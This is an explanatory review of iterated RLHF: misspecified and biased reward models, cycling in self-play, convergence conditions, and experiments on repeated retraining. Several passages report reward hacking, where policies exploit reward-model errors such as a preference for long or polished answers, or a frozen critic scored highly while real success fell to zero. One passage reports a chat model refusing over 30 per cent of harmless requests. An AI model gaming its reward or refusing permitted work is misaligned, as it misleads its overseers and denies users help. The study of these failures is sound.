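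Testing for cycles requires many labels per pair. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to find a cycle isn't evidence that preferences are transitive, and develops a test that can provide such evidence. If the observed majorities among three responses form a ranking, the test needs 106 comparisons of each pair to reach the 5 per cent level when every majority is 60 per cent, and 423 when every majority is 55 per cent. But the test checks only whether majorities are transitive, and the reward model can rank A, B and C wrongly even though their majorities are transitive.

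One check that needs no new data is to refit the reward model with different weights on the existing examples. If the model class contained the true reward, then with enough labels the weights would make no difference, so a large change in the ranking of the best responses suggests misspecification.

Developers can also measure the shortfall without using the bound. For a few hundred prompts, one group of people could choose the best of 20 responses from ν, and another group could compare that choice with the current policy's response. The result would include the effect of every reward model error on those prompts.

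### Labels that are consistently wrong

In all these measurements, people's labels are the standard. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, a reward model can predict them perfectly, with no regret and no modelling error, and still reward the wrong responses.

Xing shows that this happens if labellers give each response a fixed bonus for its format. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point more than a wrong one, but the wrong one gets a 1.5-point bonus for its polished format. Labellers then prefer the wrong answer 62 per cent of the time, as if it were half a point better. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these labels without error, and training favours polish over correctness.

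The regret bound still holds here, but its r* is the reward implied by the labels. If that reward differs by at most e points per response from what people would endorse after careful checking, the shortfall measured by that careful standard can be up to 2e points larger. More rounds, more labels and a larger network don't reduce this extra error. Xing proves that comparison data alone can't identify it, because any reward can explain the data if labellers' biases can vary from pair to pair.

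Labellers can also differ in ways that the loss doesn't reveal. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers are beginners, who choose a technical answer over a simple one 45 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent are experts, who choose it 95 per cent of the time. Together, they choose the technical answer in 65 per cent of comparisons. A reward model can match that figure exactly and then favour technical answers for everyone, including beginners. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise comparisons can't identify such groups and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

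The way developers build a dataset can guarantee that some Bradley–Terry reward fits it exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this happens if the winning response always comes from one source and the losing response independently from another. For example, developers may pair answers from a strong and a weak model and automatically mark the strong model's answer as preferred. The fitted reward then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to give a response, whether or not people like it.

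Labelling errors are easier to find when one person gives very similar items different scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of scores that people gave from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases in one dataset and 36 per cent in the other. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

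These inconsistencies were partly systematic. In the dataset on harmful prompts, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and excluding inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

Repeating questions can't reveal that an annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that annotator's answers are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria and testing whether different groups use them differently. For errors that annotators overlook, developers could have specialists recheck a random sample of comparisons with more time and better tools. They could then estimate the bias by comparing the specialists' labels with the original ones, as long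 as the specialists don't share it.

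## Crux: averaged policies against the last policy

The bound for pooled refitting applies to both the mixture of all the policies in the sequence and the best single policy, while the basic self-play theorem applies only to the mixture. But developers usually deploy the last policy. If people's preferences come from a true reward, at least one policy in the sequence is as good as the mixture, so developers only have to find it. If preferences form a cycle, the mixture can be good even though every policy in it is easy to beat.

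### Self-play on a cycle

Suppose that 80 per cent of judges prefer answer A to B, 80 per cent prefer B to C, and 80 per cent prefer C to A, as in rock, paper, scissors. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Exponential-weights self-play raises the share of answers that often beat the current policy. Starting close to equilibrium with a step size of η = 4, it runs as follows.

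| Round | Shares of A, B and C | Best rival's win rate against this policy | Best rival's win rate against the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.23, 0.30, 0.47 | 57% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.48, 0.43, 0.09 | 60% | 52% |
| 15 | 0.23, 0.03, 0.75 | 66% | 53% |
| 20 | 0.01, 0.78, 0.21 | 67% | 53% |

In round 17 the policy gives C 87 per cent of the time, and a rival that always gives B beats it in 75 per cent of comparisons. Self-play has made all 19 later policies easier to beat than the starting policy, while the average policy has barely changed.

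Near the equilibrium, each update moves the policy at right angles to its displacement, because the answers that gain are those that beat the overrepresented one. A step at right angles to the radius of a circle always ends outside the circle. If a is the cycle margin, meaning how far each majority exceeds one half (0.3 here), the distance from equilibrium grows each round by the factor

√(1 + a²η²/3)

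This is 1.22 at η = 4 and 1.0006 at η = 0.2. Smaller steps slow the drift but never bring the policy closer. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that a large class of no-regret algorithms, including follow-the-regularized-leader, behaves this way in zero-sum games, and that the strategies can even become chaotic.

### On-policy sampling and a moving reference

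Chen and colleagues analyse a family of retraining loops that includes this one. In their model, the next policy is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(η · P(y ≻ μ_t))

where μ_t = λπ_t + (1−λ)π_0 is the source of the responses that people compare. The on-policy share λ is the fraction of those responses that come from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source π_0. The reference-refresh share α controls how closely the reference follows the current policy. At α = 0 the reference never changes, and at α = 1 it is always the latest policy. The formula assumes unlimited labels in each round and uses only the newest ones.

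For three answers in a cycle, with π_ref and π_0 both giving each answer a third of the time, Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unstable if

α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1

A policy that starts near the equilibrium then circles it without settling. They also prove that the loop converges to a single policy from any start if

α + (ηλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

Here ‖P − ½‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix of margins can stretch a vector, which is √3 · a for the three-answer cycle. With a = 0.3, a fixed reference and fully on-policy sampling (α = 0, λ = 1), the second condition guarantees convergence for η below 3.85 and the first shows instability for η above 5.77. These thresholds differ by a factor of 1.5 because the convergence proof has to cover policies split evenly between two answers, whose shares react to scores 1.5 times as strongly as at the equilibrium. If half of the responses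 come from π_0, both thresholds double.

The convergence condition is harder to use for text because the norm can grow with the number of possible responses. If each of the three answers has 100 equally likely paraphrases, the threshold falls from 3.85 to 0.0385, although the loop behaves as before. Measuring distance by log-odds avoids this. If two policies' log-odds differ by at most s for every pair of responses, the probability of any set of responses differs by at most s/4, and the difference between two responses' win rates changes by at most s/2. One update therefore multiplies s by at most α + ηλ/2. With a fixed reference and on-policy sampling, the loop converges for any η below 2, however many responses there are and whatever people prefer. But η = 2 is a small update, since it multiplies the odds of a response that always wins, relative to one that always loses, by only 7.4.

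### Which of these loops have no regret

The self-play in the table has α = 1 and λ = 1. It is a no-regret algorithm if developers shrink η roughly in proportion to 1/√T for longer runs. It is also unstable at every η, by the first condition. With α = 1 and λ below 1, the same algorithm has no regret against μ_t, so it learns to beat a blend of itself and π_0.

If α stays fixed below 1, the learner gives a win rate from s rounds ago only α^s times the weight of the newest one. At α = 0, it responds only to the newest policy. This learner is not a no-regret algorithm, because an opponent that keeps changing can always exploit its discounting of older rounds. In self-play, however, it settles when η is small, while the no-regret learner never does.

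Follow-the-leader can do both. Suppose the learner responds to the average of all its past policies:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ average of π_1, …, π_t))

A learner that uses the whole history picks the policy with the highest total KL-penalised win rate over all past rounds. The penalty makes the losses strongly convex, so regret is of order log T. In the three-answer cycle, this learner's small displacements from equilibrium shrink roughly as 1/t at any η. At η = 8, a learner that uses only the newest policy moves about 39 per cent further from equilibrium each round, until the shares get close to 0 or 1. After 100 rounds, the learner that uses the whole history is at about 4 per cent of its starting distance. Keeping old data can therefore make the last policy converge, in addition to the average.

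### Collapse onto one response

When preferences form a clear ranking, the loop doesn't cycle, but its answers can lose variety. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and 60 per cent of people prefer A. A's win rate is then 10 percentage points higher than B's against any policy, so each round adds 0.1η to the log-odds of A. With η = 1 and a reference that gives both answers equally often, the policy settles at 52.5 per cent A if the reference is fixed and at 88 per cent A if α = 0.95. At α = 1, it reaches 99.3 per cent after 50 rounds and keeps rising.

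More generally, if a loop with α below 1 settles, the log-odds between two responses equal their log-odds under π_ref plus η/(1−α) times the difference in their win rates. Refreshing the reference by 95 per cent (α = 0.95) has the same long-run effect as multiplying the tilt by 20. Developers who replace the reference after each round are gradually removing the KL penalty, though they may think they are keeping it.

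Chen and colleagues prove that at α = 1 the policy puts all its probability on the top response if preferences are strongly transitive and no two neighbours in the ranking are exactly tied. For α below 1, they prove that the top response's share approaches 1 as ηλ/(1−α) grows, but their bound gives no information when sampling is fully on-policy. They argue that a more diverse reference can't fundamentally prevent this concentration, because its influence fades over the rounds. But the formula for the settled policy still includes the reference's log-odds in full, so a reference that strongly favours other responses can still limit the top response's share.

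By majority vote, the collapsed last policy is the best in the sequence, and so no worse than the average, because it gives A most often. It is worse for the 40 per cent who prefer B. Collapse also makes retraining less effective, because most pairs sampled from a collapsed policy contain the same answer twice, so their labels carry no information.

In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a related loop, in which a model trains on its own outputs after its owner and then the public have filtered them. They prove that if both filters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, no such loop can simultaneously preserve diversity, give the owner and the public equal influence, and make the result independent of the starting point.

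### Simulations with HelpSteer scores

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions with HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people scored on several attributes. They took prompts with four responses and, for each pair, picked one attribute at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. Because pairs could use different attributes, this procedure can create cycles that no annotator expressed. It produced 118 cyclic preference matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones.

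They then ran the update formula for 3,000 rounds on each matrix, starting from equal shares. On the cyclic matrices, the policy varied more over time when α or ηλ was larger, although some matrices oscillated much less than others. On the strongly transitive matrices, raising either setting drove the final policy close to a single response. The simulations used known preferences and did not train or sample a language model. The results show that the three-answer result extends to other four-response matrices, but not how often real preferences make a language model oscillate. Only 2.3 per cent of the matrices used were cyclic, even with a method that encourages cycles.

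### When retraining settles

Ross and Bagnell's lemma about the last policy requires the policies' behaviour to converge. For single responses, if the last policy and the mixture never differ by more than 10 percentage points in the probability of any set of responses, and no two rewards differ by more than 2 points, then the last policy's average reward is at most 0.2 points below the mixture's. This guarantee holds for text but is loose, because two policies can write equally good answers that almost never match word for word.

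*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) gives a condition for convergence in algorithms like DAgger, which refit on all past data. The condition depends on θ, which is the sensitivity of the loss's slope to changes in the policy that generates the data, divided by the curvature of the loss. The policies converge if θ is below 1, but can get steadily worse if it is above 1.

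Their example reduces to a policy that is a single number, x. Running the policy creates a target of θx, and the next policy is the best fit to the targets so far. The perfect policy is x = 0, because its target is also 0 and its loss is zero. The table below adds negative values of θ, for which the target moves in the opposite direction from x, and a learner that fits only the newest target.

| Reaction θ | Fitting only the newest target | Fitting all targets so far |
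|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.31 |
| −3 | 1, −3, 9, −27 | 1, −3, 3, −1 |
| 10 | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 1, 10, 55, 220 |

With θ = −3, the learner that uses all targets reaches exactly 0 in the fifth round and stays there. Old data protect against overshooting, even when the reaction is stronger than Cheng and Boots's condition allows. They don't protect against a self-reinforcing reaction, and they slow convergence when the reaction is mild.

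Iterated RLHF can have both kinds of reaction. If the reward model overrates a response, the policy produces it more often, people label it, and its score falls, though this correction may overshoot. If labellers come to like a style because they see it often, the reaction reinforces itself, and pooling the labels won't stop it.

The case of θ = 10 also shows that we may learn little about a class from its modelling error. The class contains a perfect policy, but no single number fits the targets of 10, 100 and 550 that the loop produces. The theorem for the best policy in the sequence still holds, and here that policy is the one the loop started with.

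Cheng and Boots prove that when θ is below 1, the last policy's excess loss shrinks in proportion to N^(2(θ−1)) over N rounds, and that no better rate holds in general. Cutting the excess to a tenth therefore takes 10 times as many rounds at θ = 0.5 and 100,000 times as many at θ = 0.9.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, found a similar condition for learners that refit only on the newest data. Let ε be the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far their distribution moves for each unit of change in the model. Let γ be the curvature of the loss, and let β limit how fast its slope changes when the model or the data change. If

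ε < γ/β

the models converge to a stable point, where refitting on the data the model produces returns the same model. The distance to that point shrinks by at least the factor εβ/γ each round. After four rounds, at most 6 per cent of the distance remains if the factor is 0.5, but as much as 66 per cent may remain if it is 0.9.

If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail at any sensitivity above zero. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which the model alternates between 1 and −1 forever. A large tilt makes the condition hard for a reward model to meet because it makes the policy, and so the data, more sensitive to small changes in the scores. It can also make the log loss almost flat by leading the policy to responses on which nearly everyone agrees. Neither theorem applies directly to neural networks, and neither do the regret rates.

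Convergence is easier when some of the data do not depend on the learner. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a fixed share of the data always comes from such a source, the loop can converge at a higher sensitivity, and at twice the sensitivity if that share is one half. This is another reason to keep sampling from a fixed source ν. However, if the source changes over time, the stable point moves with it.

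Repeated retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point lies close to the best model when the sensitivity ε is small compared with the curvature γ. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where β is the smoothness constant of the loss. Retraining converges on these problems, but the model it reaches has the highest loss of all the models when each is judged on the data it produces. If a reward model stops changing, developers can therefore conclude only that another round of the same procedure would change little.

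None of these conditions matters if the reward model can be exactly right. Chen and colleagues prove that, as long as every response has some chance of appearing, DPO reaches the same policy whichever responses people compare if and only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. When they do, the loop settles after one round, given a fixed reference and enough labels. Oscillation under a fixed reference is therefore another consequence of misspecification, or of too few labels.

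### Training so that the last policy settles

Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller η, a smaller on-policy share and a more stable reference. Lowering η also changes where the loop ends up, because it keeps the policy closer to its reference. Developers can avoid this change by taking smaller steps toward the same target. The target depends on η/(1−α), so a loop with η = 10 and α = 0 has the same target as one with η = 1 and α = 0.9. In the three-answer cycle with on-policy sampling, the first loop is unstable, while in the second, small displacements shrink by about 8 per cent a round. INPO takes smaller steps in this way, which is why it could have a guarantee for its last policy.

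Cheng and Boots stabilise imitation learning by adding a fixed set of expert data to every fit, which increases the curvature without making the data more sensitive to the policy. If θ is 1.5, the expert data need a weight of just over one half relative to the rest, and adding them increases the remaining error at most 1.5-fold. Their other remedy lets the expert take some of the steps while the policy collects data. The expert has to act a little over a third of the time in a single-step task and about 99 per cent of the time in a 100-step task, so this remedy suits single responses better than long tasks.

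Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, adjust the strength of regularisation during training. They measure dynamic regret, which compares each policy with the best policy for that round's data instead of the best fixed policy for all rounds. A car that drives well on past roads on average may still drive badly on the roads it now takes, and that failure adds to dynamic regret. In simulated balancing and walking tasks, the method reduced dynamic regret and jumps between policies.

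Optimistic updates count the newest observation twice, using the second count as a guess at the next observation. In the three-answer cycle with η = 1, ordinary exponential weights moves about 1.5 per cent further from equilibrium each round, while the optimistic version moves about 1.6 per cent closer. This depends on the guess being good, and above η = 3.33, which includes the η = 4 of the first table, the optimistic version is unstable too. Cai and colleagues also cite a proof that the optimistic version's last strategy can take arbitrarily long to get close to equilibrium in some games, even though its average strategy converges quickly.

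Adding a penalty to the game gives a more dependable guarantee for the last strategy. Cai and colleagues report that a penalty about the size of the acceptable error, ε, leads to an ε-equilibrium after on the order of log(1/ε)/ε rounds. Their objections are that users must fix the number of rounds in advance and that the guarantee covers only the final round. Neither matters much to developers who plan a training run and release its last policy. However, the penalty is hard to set in practice. In *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that earlier methods of this kind were so sensitive to the penalty's weight and reference strategy that they often converged slowly, oscillated or stalled. Their own version adjusts both during training.

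### Playing the average

Cai and colleagues also found a way to turn any guarantee for the average into one for the last strategy. Each player runs an ordinary algorithm in the background but plays the running average of its strategies. The background algorithm needs to know how each option would do against the opponent's newest background strategy, and the players see results only against the opponent's average. Because payoffs are linear, they can work it out:

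newest payoffs = t · (payoffs this round) − (t − 1) · (payoffs last round)

When optimistic exponential weights runs in the background, the last strategy's distance from equilibrium after T rounds is of order (log d)/T for d options. In self-play with a step size of 1, the regret bound behind this result gives a total regret of about D, the rival's KL divergence from the starting policy. Keeping every rival with D = 20 nats below a 55 per cent win rate then takes about 400 rounds, compared with 4,000 for ordinary exponential weights.

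These figures assume exact win rates for every response. If the win rates are estimated from labels, the subtraction multiplies their errors, by about 140 in round 100. Cai and colleagues give a separate algorithm for players who see only the payoff of the option they chose. Its error shrinks as T^(−1/5), so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many rounds. For a language model, the reduction's running average is still a mixture of all the past policies, and developers would have to deploy that mixture rather than a single good network.

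### Deploying a mixture

A mixture takes less compute to run than it might seem, because each conversation uses only one model. After four rounds, developers would store four models and choose one at random for each conversation. They have to keep the same model for the whole conversation, because switching models at every word would produce a different policy that the theorems don't cover. Users would notice some inconsistency between conversations, and about a quarter of conversations would use the policy from the first round, which is probably the weakest.

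The weights needn't be equal. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models*, analyse mixtures that choose round n with probability proportional to a power of n. If the probability is proportional to n itself, the four policies get weights of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. The guarantee then depends on regret weighted the same way, so the learner also has to keep its errors low in the later rounds.

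Choosing one policy at random and giving it to everyone has the same expected reward as the mixture, if a true reward exists. But it doesn't give the same protection against rivals when preferences form a cycle. After 20 rounds of the self-play above, a random choice could give everyone the policy from round 17, which loses three quarters of its comparisons with a well-chosen rival.

Averaging the models' weights differs from mixing their policies. Suppose a tiny network gives answer A with log-odds u · v, where u and v are its two weights. One model has u = v = 2 and another has u = v = −2. Both give A 98 per cent of the time, and so does their mixture. But a model with the averaged weights, u = v = 0, gives A only half the time.

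Averaging the weights of several policies differs from mixing the policies, even for a model whose log-odds are linear in its weights, because it averages the log-odds instead of the probabilities. Suppose one policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, and another gives them with probabilities 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. An equal mixture of the two gives the third answer 9 per cent of the time, but the model with averaged weights gives it 32 per cent of the time. Averaged weights may still work well for models that are close together, but a regret bound on the mixture is no evidence that they will.

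A single network can learn to imitate the mixture from samples of its responses. If the KL divergence from the mixture to the network is 0.02 nats for a whole response, the network's probability for any set of responses differs from the mixture's by at most 0.1. The average reward then drops by at most 0.2 points if rewards differ by at most 2. For a response of 200 tokens, this allows an average error of only 0.0001 nats per token. Ren and colleagues note that in games such as poker, researchers have trained an additional network to represent the average strategy, which introduces its own errors.

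### Choosing by validation

The simplest remedy is to test the policies and deploy the best one. Cheng and Boots warn that with m samples per round, the error in choosing the best policy is of order 1/m, and running more rounds doesn't reduce it. For a loop of four rounds, the number of labels needed is manageable. Detecting that one policy beats another in 52 per cent of comparisons, at two standard errors, takes about 2,500 labels, so comparing the last policy with each of the three earlier ones would take about 7,500. The labels should come from people who compare fresh responses rather than from the latest reward model, because the last policy was trained to raise that model's scores.

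Developers can also compare the last policy with the mixture. If a true reward exists and the last policy wins 48 per cent of these comparisons, it is roughly 0.08 points behind, as long as most of the compared responses are close in reward. Any guarantee for the mixture then holds for the last policy with roughly 0.08 points added to the shortfall. This comparison requires only one set of labels and no convergence theorem.

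Comparing the last policy with the average can mislead when preferences are cyclic. In the self-play example, the policy from round 20 wins 52 per cent of its comparisons with the average of all 20 policies, but loses 67 per cent of its comparisons with a rival that always gives A. Developers who suspect a cycle have to test the last policy against rivals trained to beat it.

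## What repeated retraining has done in experiments

Judging the policies from every round takes many human labels, so researchers who study overoptimisation usually replace people with a large reward model, called the gold model. It labels the pairs used to train smaller reward models, and its scores serve as the true reward r*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this method to measure what happens when nobody refreshes the reward model. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the score roughly followed

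gold score = d · (α − β log d)

where β measures how strongly overoptimisation sets in. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

Gao and colleagues did not retrain, but they used the formula to predict the effect of retraining. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the gold score at distance d is βd log k higher than with a single round. Of the improvement from using four rounds instead of one, the second round would supply half, the third 29 per cent and the fourth 21 per cent.

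Bai, Jones and colleagues had already retrained reward models on labels from people in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected comparisons of their best policy's responses, added them to the old data, and trained new reward models and policies. To keep the responses varied, they gathered labels on responses from several saved policies at once. This mixture resembles the averaged policy, though they used it only to collect data.

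They also ran a control in which two reward models each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. The first model's data came only from early models' responses, while the second's was drawn evenly from early models, best-of-N sampling and retrained policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained against the second, so the benefit did not come from extra data alone. The final reward model was less accurate on comparisons from retrained policies (67 per cent) than on those from the early models (74 per cent). This drop need not be regret, because good responses may be hard for any reward model to tell apart.

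### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic test of iterated RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran four rounds of each design, usually with eight random seeds, and tested the policies on 2,000 other instructions.

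| Design choice | Counterpart in the theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the reward model to all labels so far | Follow-the-leader | Highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Fit it to the newest labels only | Not a no-regret algorithm | Much better than one round, worse than pooling |
| Fit it to an equal-sized sample from all rounds | Follow-the-leader on fewer labels | Slightly better than the newest labels only |
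| Combine the reward models from all rounds | None | Little gain with small reward models, more with larger ones |
| Restart the policy from the supervised model | Solving each round afresh | Most robust |
| Continue from the previous policy | A reference that moves every round | Often no recovery after overoptimisation |

The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When the policy restarted each round, the score at that divergence was positive by the fourth round, however the data were combined. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed each round. Gains flattened after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

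The KL penalty did little to restrain these policies. Its weight was 0.0001, which corresponds to a tilt of η = 10,000, so a policy that moved 200 nats from the reference incurred a penalty of only 0.02 points. Instead, the number of training steps limited how far the policies moved. At this tilt, guarantees for greedy sampling that contain factors like e^η are too loose to be useful.

By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as many labels as the models it was compared with. When Wolf and colleagues held the number of labels fixed, mixing in old ones did only slightly better than using just the newest, so most of the benefit of pooling seems to come from having more labels. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If a similar threshold applies here, a single batch falls short of it and the pool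 reaches it in the second round. The threshold may differ between setups, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for the amount of preference data. In regret theory, old data are useful because they stop the learner from forgetting and overshooting, but this experiment offers only weak evidence of that effect.

The evidence is better that it matters which policy's responses are labelled. In the fourth round, a reward model fitted only to the newest labels had no more data than the first-round model, yet it withstood optimisation much better. The policies started from the same supervised model both times, so the difference came from which policy's responses the gold model had labelled. This version of the experiment had only four seeds, but the control by Bai and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

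**Where the policy starts.** Policies that continued from their predecessors accumulated KL divergence and lost variety. After they overoptimised again in the second round, their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same rule for sampling data, restarted policies improved every round. In the bound for pooled refitting, the continued policies' failure to recover would count as optimisation error.

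A compromise was to start each round from weights partway between the previous starting point and the previous policy. Performance improved steadily on average, but the most overoptimised seeds did not recover, and the method still did worse than restarting. It worked considerably better with the larger reward model.

The starting point also determined whether the last policy was a good one to deploy. With restarts and pooled data, the last policy, from the fourth round, was the best, so it beat the average of the sequence. With continued policies, later rounds produced worse policies than earlier ones.

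Neither version tests the prediction by Gao and colleagues. Restarted policies covered the whole distance in every round instead of a fraction of it, and continued policies trained so long in each round that they overoptimised before new labels arrived.

Wolf and colleagues tried combining reward models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results of pooling the data.

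Averaging reward models' scores averages their policies' log-odds instead of their probabilities, so it doesn't produce the averaged policy. If one policy gives a response 50 per cent of the time and another gives it 0.005 per cent of the time, their mixture gives it about 25 per cent of the time. A policy trained on the averaged scores gives it about 0.5 per cent of the time, before rescaling. A very low score from one reward model can therefore nearly eliminate a response that the mixture would keep.

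### What the simulation can and can't confirm

The results agree with the theory's predictions that labels on the policy's own responses correct the scores of overrated ones, and that pooling is at least as good as discarding. Modelling error could also explain the remaining overoptimisation, but Wolf and colleagues did not measure modelling error or regret, and the cause may instead be that 4,000 labels are too few.

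These experiments did not test the averaged policy, the rate of improvement with T, or the coverage condition. Both responses in each pair came from the latest policy, with no fixed source ν. Pooling kept the first round's comparisons between the supervised model's responses, but by the fourth round these were only a quarter of the data, and no pair compared a supervised model's response with a trained policy's.

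Wolf and colleagues also note that the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not apply, because PPO makes the policy too sensitive to small changes in the reward model.

The test was easy in some ways. The gold model's preferences come from a single score, so they contain no cycles, and they do not change as the policy's style changes. The same model also graded the results, so any mistake it made counted as correct. People are less consistent, and a policy may learn to exploit their errors.

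In other ways, the experiment was harder than retraining in practice. The reward models were 44 to 100 times smaller than the gold model, which makes modelling error likely, and each round had few labels. A developer with larger reward models and more data could do better in four rounds.

### Fifteen generations of a chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer sequence with human labels, in which Meta trained 15 generations of a 70-billion-parameter model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta refit reward models on all the preference data collected so far and started training from a Llama 3.1 checkpoint, so the process resembles the most robust design in the simulation.

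After the public launch, each new version went through a week-long test on random groups of users. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement, which measures how much people use the product, not how good its answers are. The exception, version 12, lowered engagement per active user by 2.9 per cent. The reward model preferred version 12's responses to the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time on user conversations, above the usual 50 to 65 per cent, but only 43.7 per cent of the time on internal conversations.

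Nie and colleagues attribute this failure to overfitting the reward model. They now try to keep the reward model win rate below 65 per cent, and the next three versions improved engagement again. The limit is based largely on that one failure. Meta also tested versions on users, so it could compare them without relying on the reward model.

Other measures also got worse before they improved. The model refused more than 30 per cent of harmless requests in internal conversations around versions 5 and 6, but only about 20 per cent by version 15. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, then fell after the developers changed the labelling guidelines and training data.

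Nie and colleagues also report accuracies that allow a rough estimate of prediction regret. They tested each reward model on the next batch of labels before training on it, and also tested the final model, which had trained on every batch.

| Batch of labels | Accuracy of the previous reward model | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 73.5% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 75.4% |
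| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% |

The reward model available at the time was, on average, 16 percentage points less accurate than the final one. On conversations that annotators held live with the model, the gap was 13 points, and the earlier reward models did little better than guessing.

The theory uses log loss rather than accuracy. If each model were equally confident about every pair, and its confidence matched its accuracy, the 16-point accuracy gap would be about 0.11 nats per label. With rewards that differ by at most 2 points, the tightest version of the bound would then allow a shortfall of more than 2 points even at c = 2, so it would guarantee nothing.

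This estimate may be too high, because the final model could have memorised some of the labels. The batches also included responses from several policies and from rewriting prompts, not just from the policy trained against the previous reward model. Still, the estimate is more than 20 times the excess loss of 0.005 nats that already gave a weak guarantee. Nearly every new version raised engagement, so repeated retraining can evidently work even when regret is far too high for the theorem to give a meaningful guarantee.

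### Judges that learn during training

Other developers update the judge during a training run instead of between deployments. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) shows what can happen when the judge is not updated. The policy attempted problems with checkable answers, and the judge, a learned critic, predicted whether it would succeed. With the critic frozen, the predicted value rose from about 3 to over 80 between steps 250 and 1,500, while actual success on the same problems fell from 78 per cent to zero. Training the critic on more data beforehand did not prevent this.

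The paper's method keeps training the critic on recent outputs and adds training steps when the critic gets worse at separating successes from failures on the newest outputs. This directly controls prediction error on the current policy, instead of waiting for average regret to fall over many rounds. The method is practical because a program can check each answer with very little computation.

MiniMax, a language model company, also retrains its reward model in response to a measured problem. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that correcting a reward model's preference for long answers in advance often failed to stop the policy from exploiting it. The developers now monitor length during training and recalibrate the reward model as soon as the policy starts writing longer answers that are no better. This works for biases that developers already know to look for.

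Kimi K2 acts as its own critic on open-ended tasks, and its developers report updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers. This supplies fresh and reliable labels, but low regret on mathematics would not limit the critic's errors on essays without a coverage condition connecting the two kinds of task.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the preference reward model and adds a separate language model, which checks the policy's responses for signs of exploitation and turns them into penalties for later training. These penalties can reduce the modelling error in the bound by adding rules that the original reward model could not represent. However, they only lower scores, so they cannot help the policy find a good response that the reward model underrates.

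*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updated a policy and a reward model over two rounds. The policy did better when the reward model learned from both older preference data and comparisons of responses from before and after the policy's update than when it learned from either alone. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), an agent revised its work using advice from a critic that trained alongside it. The benefit over trying again without advice grew late in training, but that comparison doesn't show how a frozen critic would have done.

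Some developers do not retrain the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, trains a policy against an existing public reward model and releases the checkpoint from iteration 29. Counting these iterations as rounds would be misleading, because they add no new preference labels and do not refit the reward model.

### Rounds run and rounds required

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports five documented RLHF steps for Meta's Llama 2. It describes many more rounds for leading models by 2026, but their developers have not released full details. The published figures are far below the number of rounds the worst-case theorems require.

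| Loop or guarantee | Rounds |
|---|---|
| *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* | 2 |
| Wolf and colleagues | 4 |
| Llama 2 | 5 |
| Nie and colleagues | 15 |
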